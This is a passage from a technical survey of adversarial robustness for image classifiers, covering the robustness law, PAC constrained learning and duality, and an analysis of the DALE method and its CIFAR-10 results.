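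Rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but not its predictions, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of L. They prove that classifiers with about n parameters that fit noisy data must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance increased with network width.

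But having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study random-features models trained without an adversary. For common activations such as tanh, if n is well below d^1.5, the models' sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, no matter how wide they are. By contrast, a neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by its linear response to small weight changes, can reach the minimum sensitivity the law allows if its activation is symmetric around zero.

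### How both results can hold

Bubeck and Sellke's law limits the best function that a model of a given size can represent, whereas Hassani and Javanmard calculate the error of the function that training finds. The law also covers larger perturbations, whose length is a fixed fraction of the input's. Hassani and Javanmard's inputs have length about √d and their perturbations have length ε, a fraction of only ε/√d. If the inputs are rescaled to length 1, a Lipschitz constant of order √d keeps the effect of such a perturbation bounded. Putting L = √d into the law gives N ≥ n, so the number of parameters N only needs to be proportional to n.

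Even this requirement applies only if the model fits the data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches that level avoids the requirement. A smaller model can still be smooth if it leaves some training error, and Hassani and Javanmard find that such models often perform better under attack.

Larger networks have been more robust in practice. Bubeck and Sellke cite the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. If the effective dimension of MNIST images is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that between one and ten million parameters are needed. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call these comparisons highly speculative, because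 the effective dimension and noise level are uncertain and the experiments measured robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, not the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

The record-setting CIFAR-10 models also differ from the random-features model in that they train every layer and learn from large numbers of generated images as well as the original 50,000. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues cover the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. A gain from scaling up network and data together doesn't contradict a theory in which width grows while the number of examples per dimension stays fixed.

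Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust test error. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits the training data exactly, an attack of size ε can raise its average squared training error to at most (Lε)². Its error on new data is at least the noise variance σ², because no model can predict the noise. The gap between robust training error and robust test error is therefore at least σ² − (Lε)². With σ² = 0.25 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. The argument doesn't show whether a larger network would do better, because it bounds the robust test error only by the noise variance, which is a lower limit for every model.

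## Can a learner be guaranteed to meet a constraint it sees only through samples?

The tradeoffs in the last two sections leave the user to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. One way to decide is to set a limit on one loss and minimize the other. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, set out a general theory of such problems:

minimize E[ ℓ₀(f(x), y) ] subject to E[ ℓᵢ(f(x), y) ] ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

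Each expectation may use a different data distribution. In the robustness example, ℓ₀ is the loss on clean images, and the constraint limits the loss on attacked images. The learner has to estimate all of these expectations from examples.

### Why a fixed penalty weight is not enough

The usual method minimizes the objective loss plus w times the constraint loss. Learning theory gives a guarantee only for this sum, so the model may violate the constraint.

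Choosing a better weight doesn't always help. Suppose there are only three models, and the constraint loss may be at most 0.5.

| Model | Objective loss | Constraint loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |

C is the best model that meets the constraint, but no weight w gives it the lowest weighted sum. If w is below 1, A has the lowest sum, and A violates the constraint. If w is above 1, B has the lowest sum, and its objective loss is much higher than C's. At w = 1, A and B both have a sum of 1, while C has 1.1.

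### The Lagrangian and the price of a constraint

The Lagrangian turns the weights into variables, one for each constraint:

L(f, ν) = E[ ℓ₀(f(x), y) ] + Σ νᵢ( E[ ℓᵢ(f(x), y) ] − cᵢ ), with νᵢ ≥ 0

The weight νᵢ is called a dual variable, and the difference it multiplies is the slack, which is positive when the model violates the constraint. Dual ascent starts from ν = 0 and repeats two steps.

1. Keep ν fixed and find the model that minimizes L.
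2. Replace each νᵢ by νᵢ + η times the slack, or by 0 if the result is negative.

One example is the problem of minimizing (θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is (θ − 2)² + ν(θ − 1), and θ = 2 − ν/2 minimizes it. If ν starts at 0 and the step size η is 1, the first θ is 2, which violates the constraint by 1, so ν rises to 1. The next θ is 1.5, which raises ν to 1.5, and then θ is 1.25. The sequence continues towards θ = 1 and ν = 2, and θ satisfies the constraint only in the limit.

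The final ν is the rate at which the best objective would fall if the constraint were looser. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best objective from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, which is close to ν times the change in the limit, or 2 × 0.1. If the unconstrained solution already meets a constraint with room to spare, ν is 0 for that constraint.

Let d(ν) be the lowest value of L over all models. In this example, d(ν) = ν − ν²/4, which peaks at ν = 2 with the value 1, the same as the best objective under the constraint. For each model, L is a straight line in ν, and the minimum of straight lines is always concave. In the search for the best ν, any local maximum of d is therefore also a global maximum, even if the models are neural networks.

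The maximum of d cannot exceed the lowest objective loss among models that meet the constraints, because each of those models has an L no higher than its objective loss. The maximum may be lower, and the difference is called the duality gap. With models A, B and C, d(ν) is the smallest of 0.5ν, 1 − 0.5ν and 0.6. Its maximum is 0.5, and the lowest objective loss under the constraints is C's 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.1.

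Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, used a version of dual ascent to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 0.1 on its loss under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01. The method adjusts the constraint's weight during training, and the weight rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5. The resulting classifiers were considerably more robust than an ordinary one and had better clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, but they needed up to five times as many epochs as adversarial training. The researchers chose the limits by trial and error to reach particular robust accuracies, so a constraint removes the need to search for a weight only if the user knows which loss level is acceptable.

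### Learning under constraints from examples

Chamon and Ribeiro extend "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from samples, to problems with constraints. A class of models is probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every margin τ and failure probability p, returns a model meeting two conditions with probability at least 1 − p, given enough examples. The model's objective loss must be within τ of the best possible under the constraints, and each constraint loss must exceed its limit cᵢ by no more than τ. "Near-PACC" learning allows an additional fixed error in the objective that more data does not remove.

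They also claimed that solving the constrained problem directly on the sample is enough whenever the class is learnable without constraints. Chamon and colleagues refute this with an example of two models, the better of which only just meets two constraints. Both sample constraints contain the same random error, and the better model fails the first constraint if this error is positive and the second if it is negative. The learner is left with the other model, whose loss is 1/8 instead of 1/16, however large the sample.

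Their main theorem concerns the dual problem instead, and makes three main assumptions.

- **Uniform convergence.** With high probability, the sample average of every loss is within ζ of its expectation for all models at once. For classes of limited complexity, ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples.
- **A rich model class.** Take any weighted average of the models' outputs, or a limit of such averages. Some model in the class differs from this function by at most a, on average over the inputs.
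- **A strictly feasible point.** Some model meets every constraint with at least ξ to spare, after an allowance for the approximation error a. Some model also meets the sample constraints with ξ to spare.

The losses must also lie between 0 and some number B, and change at most K times as fast as the model's output. Let P be the best objective loss under the constraints, and D the highest value of the dual function computed from the sample. Then, with high probability,

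|P − D| ≤ (1 + S)(K·a + ζ)

where S bounds the sum of the optimal prices. In addition, the theorem promises that at the optimal prices some minimizer of the sample Lagrangian has expected constraint losses of at most cᵢ + ζ.

The strictly feasible point keeps the Lagrange multipliers finite. The Lagrangian at that point is at most B − ξS, where S is the sum of the multipliers. The dual function's maximum is at least 0, so S can't exceed B/ξ. If B = 1 and ξ = 0.1, S may be as large as 10. If K·a and ζ are also both 0.01, the bound on the error is 0.22, and half of that remains even with unlimited data.

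The required number of examples also depends on ξ, which depends on the unknown distribution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, therefore argue that such theorems cannot give a single sample size that works for all distributions, although the original definition of PACC learning appears to require one.

### Why the duality gap is small

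A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the usual theorem that the duality gap is zero doesn't apply. But losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the network's output, and the proof uses this convexity by moving from networks to functions and back.

1. Allow every function in the richer set from the second assumption. Averaging the outputs of two functions gives another function in the set, and its loss is at most the average of their losses. The problem is now convex and has a strictly feasible point, so its duality gap is zero.
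2. Return to networks. Tighten each constraint by K·a, solve the problem over functions, and take a network within a of the solution. Its losses differ from the solution's by at most K·a, so it meets the original constraints. Tightening the constraints costs at most their prices times K·a. The duality gap for networks is therefore at most (1 + S)K·a.
3. Replace expectations by sample averages. With the prices fixed, the Lagrangian is an ordinary weighted loss, so this changes its value by at most (1 + S)ζ for every network.

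The order matters. Sampling before returning to networks would require uniform convergence over the much larger set of functions.

### Losses that are not convex

Many requirements involve counting, such as the share of people in a group whom a classifier labels high-risk. Each person adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so the loss is not convex even in the classifier's output. Chamon and colleagues extend step 1 to such losses by using different functions on different inputs instead of averaging the functions.

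Suppose we could divide the inputs into two regions that each contribute half of A's losses and half of B's. A function that matches A in one region and B in the other has an objective loss and a constraint loss of 0.5 each. It meets the constraint, and its objective equals the maximum of the dual function, so the gap disappears.

If no single input has positive probability, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such regions exist for any number of losses and any proportion. The set of achievable losses is then convex, even though the losses themselves are not. The main proof covers classification with finitely many labels, and an appendix extends it to regression under a continuity condition.

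The larger set must contain every spliced function, including those that jump at the border between regions. Rahimi and colleagues point out that this conflicts with uniform convergence, which is easier to achieve with small classes. Using one fixed class for both purposes leaves the error K·a. Their alternative uses kernel models (weighted sums of similarity functions) and lets their size limit grow with the sample. The error in the optimal value then tends to zero.

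In a test of the non-convex version, Chamon and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The constraint allowed the classifier to predict reoffending in each racial group at most 1% more often than overall. Without the constraint, it predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-American defendants and 38.4% of all defendants. With the constraint, the rate for African-Americans on test data was 1.5% above the average across races. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

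### The trained model may violate the constraint

The bound on |P − D| concerns an optimal value, but a user needs a model. With models A, B and C, the optimal multiplier ν is 1, where A and B tie. If dual ascent starts at ν = 0.9 with step size 0.4, it selects A, whose violation raises ν to 1.1. It then selects B, which lowers ν back to 0.9. This cycle repeats forever, so the algorithm never selects C. A violates the constraint, and B meets it with an objective loss of 1.

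The theorem guarantees only that some minimizer is nearly feasible, as B is, and does not bound that minimizer's objective loss. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) calls this a standard difficulty of non-convex duality and suggests checking for it after training by multiplying each constraint's dual variable by its slack. For B this gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is exactly how much its objective loss exceeds the dual optimum.

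With several constraints, there may not be even one feasible minimizer. Suppose two models both minimize the Lagrangian. One exceeds the first limit by 0.5 and meets the second with 0.5 to spare, and the other does the reverse. Their slacks average to zero on each constraint, so the dual variables can be optimal although neither model is feasible. The proof by Chamon and colleagues misses this case because it sets negative slacks to zero, so they cannot cancel violations. Rahimi and colleagues explain that without convexity, the dual solution determines only an average of constraint losses over several near-minimizers.

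Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's final model may not be feasible or near-optimal. They prove a guarantee for a randomized classifier, which picks one of the models from training at random for each prediction. For example, choosing models A and B equally often gives an average of 0.5 for both losses. But the user has to store many models, and two people with identical data may get different predictions.

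### When is the final model nearly feasible?

In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) trained a small network on COMPAS, requiring its predictions to stay nearly the same when only a defendant's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations.

The theorem nevertheless covers every function in the class that minimizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Each minimizer's constraint losses differ from those of the best unrestricted function by at most a constant times √a, where a is the class's approximation error. A richer class has a smaller a and therefore a tighter bound on violations, but halving the bound requires reducing a to a quarter of its size.

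The main new assumption is that the objective is strongly convex in the model's output, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Two different functions then cannot both minimize the Lagrangian, as A and B do, because their average would have a lower Lagrangian than either. Each choice of multipliers therefore has a single minimizer, and a small change in the multipliers changes its constraint losses only slightly. A network that nearly minimizes the Lagrangian must have constraint losses close to the minimizer's.

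In the COMPAS experiment, the final network was about as accurate and as fair as the randomized classifier. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the model class became richer.

The theorem still requires a good deal:

- The constraint losses must be convex and smooth in the output, which excludes the counts that the 2021 paper had added. Squared error satisfies the strong convexity condition, but cross-entropy as a function of raw scores generally doesn't, because it flattens out as the scores grow.
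- The strictly feasible function must meet the constraints by more than before, and no constraint may be redundant to first order at the solution.
- Training must find a global minimum of the Lagrangian. A second result allows a small error, but applies to the iteration with the best prices, which need not be the last.
- The analysis uses true expectations, so it leaves out the sampling error that the earlier theorem bounded.

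In practice, researchers usually take a few gradient steps between updates to the Lagrange multipliers instead of minimizing fully. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) reports that even one step per update can produce feasible models that perform well, but the convergence theorems don't cover this shortcut.

Another remedy, *AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025), changes the Lagrangian by adding α times the squared slack to each constraint's term and holding that term constant once the constraint is satisfied by a large enough margin. With ν = 1 and α = 1, A and B both score 0.75 and C scores 0.6, so the method selects C and the duality gap disappears. Boero and colleagues prove full PACC learnability, without the fixed error, and show that the models approach feasibility during training. On COMPAS, the share of predictions that changed when the recorded gender did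 fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

Their proof assumes conditions on the second derivatives at the solution, which a user can't easily check beforehand. Rahimi and colleagues add that α needs tuning and can make the optimization numerically unstable. They show that the ordinary Lagrangian can also give exact guarantees for their kernel models if the dual function has no kink at its peak and the trained models meet a further condition on how they behave as data grow. With A, B and C, the dual function has a kink at ν = 1, where its slope changes from 0.5 to −0.5.

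A user can also test the finished model on fresh examples. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 examples is within 0.02 of the expected loss with probability above 99.9%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The test needs no assumptions about duality, but it can only reject a bad model, not find a better one. When the constraint is on robustness, the test measures the loss under the chosen attack, which may be well below the loss under the worst perturbation.

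## What changes when robustness is written as infinitely many constraints?

Robey and colleagues apply constrained learning to adversarial training and look for the most robust classifier among those whose clean loss is at most c:

minimize E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ] subject to E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ≤ c

The constraint is on the clean loss, which anyone can measure on fresh images without running an attack. The constraint's dual variable ν works as in the previous section. In a new step, Robey and colleagues also turn the maximum inside the objective into constraints, one for every perturbation.

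### From a maximum to an average

Leave the clean constraint aside for now and take a single example (x, y). Write ℓ(δ) for the loss when the perturbation is δ. The largest loss is the smallest number t that no perturbation exceeds:

minimize t subject to ℓ(δ) ≤ t for every δ in Δ

If Δ contained only three perturbations, with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the smallest t that satisfies all three constraints would be 0.9. A real perturbation set is continuous, so there are infinitely many constraints. Optimization theorists call such problems semi-infinite. In the full problem, each example has its own bound t(x, y), and training minimizes the average of these bounds.

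Each constraint receives a weight λ(δ) ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is

t + ∫ λ(δ)(ℓ(δ) − t) dδ = t(1 − ∫ λ(δ) dδ) + ∫ λ(δ)ℓ(δ) dδ

Since t may be any number, minimizing over t gives minus infinity unless the weights integrate to 1. The useful weights are therefore probability densities, and the dual problem is to find the density with the highest average loss:

maximize ∫ λ(δ)ℓ(δ) dδ over all densities λ on Δ

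With the three perturbations above, λ would put all its weight on the one with loss 0.9. The two problems also have the same value for a continuous set, because an average can't exceed the maximum, and a density concentrated close enough to the worst perturbation has an average loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Robust training is therefore equivalent to minimizing the highest average loss that any distribution of perturbations λ(δ | x, y) can produce.

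Some familiar training methods correspond to a fixed λ. A Gaussian λ, for example, gives data augmentation with Gaussian noise. These methods minimize a quantity smaller than the robust risk, because a distribution chosen in advance is rarely the worst one for the network being trained.

The dual is linear in λ, however complicated the network. The loss can have many peaks as a function of δ, but any local maximum of a linear problem is also a global one. However, λ has a value for every δ in Δ, so solving the problem directly would require knowing the loss at every δ.

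### The shape of the best distribution

To find a formula for λ, Robey and colleagues put a cap on ∫ λ². A tall, narrow density has a large ∫ λ², so the cap limits how sharply λ may concentrate. Give the cap a price of γ/2 and the condition that λ integrates to 1 a price of μ. One can then choose λ separately at each δ, by maximizing

ℓ(δ)λ − μλ − (γ/2)λ²

The derivative is zero at λ = (ℓ(δ) − μ)/γ. A density can't be negative, so

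λ*(δ) = [ (ℓ(δ) − μ)/γ ]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Perturbations with a loss below μ never occur, and above μ their density grows in proportion to the excess. Once γ is fixed, μ follows from the requirement that the total probability is 1.

For example, let δ be a single number between −1 and 1 and let the loss be 1 − |δ|, which peaks at 1 when δ = 0. For γ up to 1, λ* is a triangle centred on 0 that extends √γ to either side. The average loss under λ* is 1 − √γ/3.

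| Distribution | μ | Perturbations used | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (very large γ) | very negative | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| γ = 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.667 |
| γ = 0.01 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.967 |
| γ = 0.0001 | 0.99 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.997 |

Robey and colleagues call the choice μ = 0 "over-smoothed". The density is then simply proportional to the loss.

No row reaches 1, and no density can. This conflicts with the paper's proposition that the formula solves the uncapped problem for some positive γ. The proof starts from an optimal density and uses its finite ∫ λ² as the cap, but in the example no optimal density exists. When ∫ λ² is capped at q ≥ 2/3, the best average loss is 1 − 2/(9q), which keeps rising as q grows. An optimal density exists only if the loss equals its maximum throughout a region of Δ.

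The "maximum" over densities is a supremum, a value that densities can approach without reaching, and the formula gives the best density for a chosen amount of smoothing. In a later paper, *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022), Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, two of whom did the original research, write a supremum and note that smoothing leaves a gap to the worst case.

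### Do worst-case perturbations still have to be found?

Because the densities include no single-point distributions, Robey and colleagues conclude that finding worst-case perturbations is "not essential" to solving the robust training problem. This is true in the narrow sense that training doesn't need the exact maximizer, since perturbations whose loss is within 0.03 of the maximum give the robust risk to within 0.03.

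But it does need perturbations that are nearly as bad as the worst one. If the average loss under λ is within 0.03 of the maximum, at most half of the probability can be on perturbations with a loss more than 0.06 below the maximum. In the example with γ = 0.01, every sampled perturbation lies within 0.1 of the peak, so drawing the samples requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

Suppose the loss has a broad hill of height 0.8 and a narrow spike of height 1. PGD will often climb the hill and miss the spike. A density with μ above 0.8 lies entirely on the spike, so sampling from it requires finding the spike, which is as hard as in the original maximization. A smaller μ makes the samples easier to draw, but they include perturbations from the hill and understate the worst loss.

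For models linear in their weights, such as kernel models, the robust loss is already convex in the weights if the underlying loss is convex, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Robey and colleagues also write that the reformulation turns a nonconvex problem into a convex one for these models, but the nonconvex part is the search over δ, which the sampler still has to carry out.

### The algorithm

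The training method, DALE (for "dual adversarial learning"), uses the over-smoothed density as its target, partly because nobody knows the right γ and μ in advance. DALE draws from this density using Langevin sampling, which moves a point uphill on the log of a density while adding random noise. This requires only the gradient, so DALE doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. For each batch of images, DALE takes the following steps.

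1. Start with δ = 0 for every image.
2. Repeat L times: δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign(∇ log ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + √(2ηT) · ξ) ]. Here ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution, and the "temperature" T sets its strength.
3. Update the network's weights by a gradient step on the loss at x + δ plus ν times the loss at x.
4. Update ν by a small step of dual ascent, with the average clean loss minus c as the slack.

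If T is 0, step 2 is PGD. The logarithm makes no difference, because it changes the gradient's length but not the signs of its entries. Robey and colleagues therefore describe PGD as a limiting case of their sampler.

In their experiments the sampler is very close to that limit. They tried noise coefficients √(2ηT) from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶ and found that robust accuracy began to fall above 10⁻⁴, the value they used for CIFAR-10. The noise is added inside the sign function, so it can reverse a step only for pixels whose gradient is about as small as the noise.

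More noise would hurt, as a short calculation shows. If random noise gives an average loss m with variance v, the over-smoothed density gives an average loss of m + v/m. In the one-dimensional example this is 0.5 + (1/12)/0.5 = 0.667, well above the 0.5 from random noise. If δ instead has 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 image, and the loss is 1 minus the average of their absolute values, the maximum is still 1 and random noise still gives 0.5. But the variance is 3,072 times smaller, so the over-smoothed density gives only 0.50005. A sampler that drew from this density accurately would train the network on what is practically random noise.

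The low temperature avoids this by changing the density being sampled. Standard Langevin sampling, with Gaussian noise and a plain gradient step, settles at temperature T on a density proportional to the loss raised to the power 1/T. With a noise coefficient of 10⁻⁴ and the PGD baseline's step size of 2/255, 1/T is about 1.6 million. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, the average loss under a density with that power is 0.998. DALE's perturbations are thus strong because of the nearly noiseless gradient ascent, which the over-smoothed density does not describe.

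Robey and colleagues use a plot as evidence that DALE finds stronger perturbations than PGD. They projected perturbations of MNIST digits onto the two directions in which the images vary most, and DALE's perturbations varied less than PGD's along the second direction. This is weak evidence, because variation among images doesn't measure how much a perturbation raises the loss.

### The guarantee

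The generalization bound adapts the theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro. Let P be the best robust loss under the clean constraint and D the optimal value of the dual problem on the training sample. As before, a is the approximation error of the network class, K bounds how fast the loss changes with the network's output, and ζ is the sampling error. The published bound holds with high probability:

|P − D| ≤ K·a + (1 + ν)ζ

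where ν is the larger of two optimal dual variables, one for the sample problem and one for the problem with unlimited data and a convex class of functions. In addition, some minimizer of the sample Lagrangian has a clean loss of at most c + ζ. As the previous section explained, the network that training returns need not be that minimizer.

The new difficulty in the proof is that an adversary may move *x* to any nearby point, including one where a network that approximates a given function well on average may still fail. Robey and colleagues therefore require the approximation error to be at most *a* at every input. They also assume uniform convergence for the robust loss, citing growing but incomplete evidence.

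The K·a term in the bound is too small. As in the general proof, tightening the clean limit by K·a can raise the optimal value by up to ν·K·a, but the step comparing the Lagrangians for the original and tightened limits omits this increase. Including it gives a bound of (1 + ν)(K·a + ζ), where ν must also bound the dual variable of the tightened problem. The general theorem has the same form. For K·a = ζ = 0.01 and ν = 10, the correction raises the bound from 0.12 to 0.22.

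The paper also bounds the dual variable ν. If some classifier has zero clean loss and a robust loss R, then ν is at most R/c, where c is the limit on the clean loss, because a larger ν would make the Lagrangian negative for that classifier. With R = 8, the bound is 10 for c = 0.8 and 80 for c = 0.1, so a strict limit on the clean loss can make the guarantee much weaker.

These results concern the true maximum of the loss over δ. Training uses the perturbations that the sampler finds, and the theorem does not bound how far their loss falls below that maximum.

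### CIFAR-10 results

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, a common mid-sized architecture, with the usual ε of 8/255. For the perturbed images, DALE used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed image, instead of cross-entropy with the true label. It used this loss both to find the perturbation and to train against it. The loss comes from TRADES, an earlier penalty method that minimizes clean cross-entropy plus β times the KL term. A network that gives the same output for every image has a KL loss of zero, so in this version of DALE only the constraint on the clean loss makes the network learn to classify.

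The limit c applies to the clean cross-entropy. At c = 0.8, the network must give the true label a typical (geometric mean) probability of at least 45%. This limit doesn't translate directly into an accuracy, so a user who wants a certain clean accuracy still has to try several values of c.

PGD-20 in the table is an attack with 20 steps. MART is another penalty method. The last three rows come from an ablation in which ν stayed fixed throughout training.

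| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| MART | 78.9 | 49.8 |
| DALE, c = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, c = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, c = 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| DALE, fixed ν = 1 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

With c = 0.8, DALE beats all three robust baselines in both columns. Its half-point lead over TRADES under attack is about one standard error of a single accuracy measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, but its 4.3-point lead in clean accuracy is much larger. A separate table in the paper gives 83.8% clean accuracy for the same setting, with identical accuracies under attack. An epoch of DALE took 423 seconds, about the same as TRADES and 15 times as long as ordinary training.

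The limit c controls the trade-off. As it rose from 0.1 to 1.1, clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a run with c = 0.7, the dual variable rose while the clean loss was above the limit and fell once the network met it, as intended. For the larger ResNet-50 networks, accuracy under attack did not rise steadily with c. It peaked at 52.0% for c = 0.6 and fell to 49.9% at c = 1.1. Loosening a constraint can never worsen the best attainable robust loss, so this decline must come from training, from generalization to new images, or from the difference between the KL loss and accuracy under PGD.

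Robey and colleagues conclude from the ablation that DALE's robustness depends on updating ν. The results only partly support this. A fixed weight of 0.1 beats the constrained version with c = 0.5 on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. At c = 0.4, the constrained network matches the fixed-weight one's clean accuracy of 86.4%, but its accuracy under attack is 44.3% rather than 49.5%. The constrained version does reach 50% to 52% under attack, which no fixed weight in the table does. But among the fixed weights, accuracy under attack was highest at 0.1, the smallest tested, so the ablation doesn't show whether a smaller weight would do better.

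The ablation also casts doubt on whether the constraint explains DALE's lead over TRADES. With a fixed ν, DALE minimizes the KL term plus ν times the clean loss, which is the TRADES objective with β = 1/ν, apart from an overall scale. The TRADES baseline used β = 6, which corresponds to ν ≈ 0.17. Fixing ν at 0.1 and 0.2, on either side of that value, gave clean accuracies of 86.4% and 86.8%, about six points above TRADES, with almost the same accuracy under attack. Something other than the dual update must account for those six points. One reason may be the overall scale, which changes the effective learning rate and the relative strength of the penalty on large weights.

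Another experiment varied the number of attack steps during training. With three steps and c = 1, DALE reached 84.0% clean accuracy and 50.2% accuracy under PGD-20, while PGD training with 20 steps reached 83.0% and 48.3%. The two methods again used different losses, and the next section covers how much that choice matters.

### The missing stronger test

The paper tests robustness only with PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, although AutoAttack had been available for a year. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) still describes AutoAttack as the most reliable evaluation. Robey and colleagues also chose hyperparameters by accuracy under PGD on a small validation set, which favours networks that resist this attack.

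The two tests can give very different results. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast one-step method scores 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The gap also varies between models. For five CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 attacks, Croce and Hein found accuracies 0.09 to 3.92 percentage points below the published ones. DALE leads PGD training by 2.0 points at c = 0.8, so AutoAttack could plausibly change the ranking.

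Robey's 2024 dissertation reprints the same tables, without AutoAttack results. Its main claim is that DALE performs similarly to state-of-the-art baselines and outperforms them in some cases, which is more modest than the 2021 claim that DALE "outperforms state-of-the-art baselines".

### Where smoothing is an advantage

The over-smoothed density has worked well for data augmentation, which doesn't require finding the worst case. Data augmentation trains a network on rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of its images to improve its performance on new, unaltered ones. Too much augmentation can harm accuracy, and the right amount depends on the dataset. Hounie and colleagues minimize the clean loss subject to a limit on the average loss over transformed images, drawing each transformation with probability proportional to the loss it produces.

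Hounie and colleagues sample with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which needs no gradients. It starts from a random transformation and proposes another. If the proposal has a higher loss, it replaces the current transformation. If it has a lower loss, it replaces the current one with a probability equal to its loss divided by the current loss, so a proposal with loss 1 replaces a transformation with loss 2 half of the time. Two steps per image were enough. They warn that the method converges slowly in high dimensions, but describing a rotation or a shift takes only one or two numbers, compared with 3,072 for a pixel perturbation.

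Training with a given value of the dual variable ν is equivalent to leaving an image unchanged with probability 1/(1 + ν) and transforming it otherwise. At ν = 1, the network sees a transformed image half of the time. If the network meets the limit without augmentation, ν falls to zero and augmentation stops.

On CIFAR-100, a network trained this way classified 81.19% of test images correctly, compared with 79.86% for TrivialAugment, a simple method that uses a fixed uniform distribution. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture reached 97.05%, compared with 96.32%. The gains were smaller for a larger network, and in one CIFAR-100 setting and one on house numbers the method was slightly less accurate than the best alternative. Its sampler also gave lower test errors than uniform sampling under the same limits. The limit still has to be tuned, which was done here by grid search, though a wide range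 of values improved on training without augmentation.

Other researchers have used the formulation for problems where a condition must hold at every point of a region. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (Moro and Chamon, 2024) trains networks to solve differential equations. The usual approach penalizes the average error at a fixed set of points in space and time, and its results depend heavily on the choice of points and penalty weights. Moro and Chamon instead limit the largest average error over all square-integrable distributions of points. They prove that if this maximum is zero, the network satisfies the equation in the standard weak sense, provided the number of space dimensions is small enough relative to the order of the equation. Sampling then moves the test points to where the error is large.

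Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022) return to the Lipschitz constant in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*. They consider data that lie on a curved surface within a higher-dimensional space and require the learned function to be smooth everywhere on that surface. The dual of this problem is a familiar smoothness penalty, except that each location has its own weight, which changes during training. The method also estimates the learned function's Lipschitz constant.

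## Does standard adversarial training maximize the wrong quantity?

PGD and DALE both search for perturbations that raise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, but an attack is meant to cause an error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that these aims can conflict, and that the conflict explains why tests with common attacks overstate robustness and why robust networks often get worse late in training.

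### The argument

The argument has five steps.

1. The goal is a low robust error. For a single example, this error is 1 if some perturbation in Δ makes the classifier wrong and 0 otherwise.
2. Gradient methods can't work with this quantity directly. It jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction.
3. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss that is never smaller than the error. Cross-entropy qualifies after rescaling. If a prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. The loss divided by ln 2 is then at least 1.
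4. The defender can safely minimize such an upper bound. If the average rescaled loss falls to 0.1, the classifier makes errors on at most 10% of the inputs.
5. The attacker wants to maximize the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity below it.

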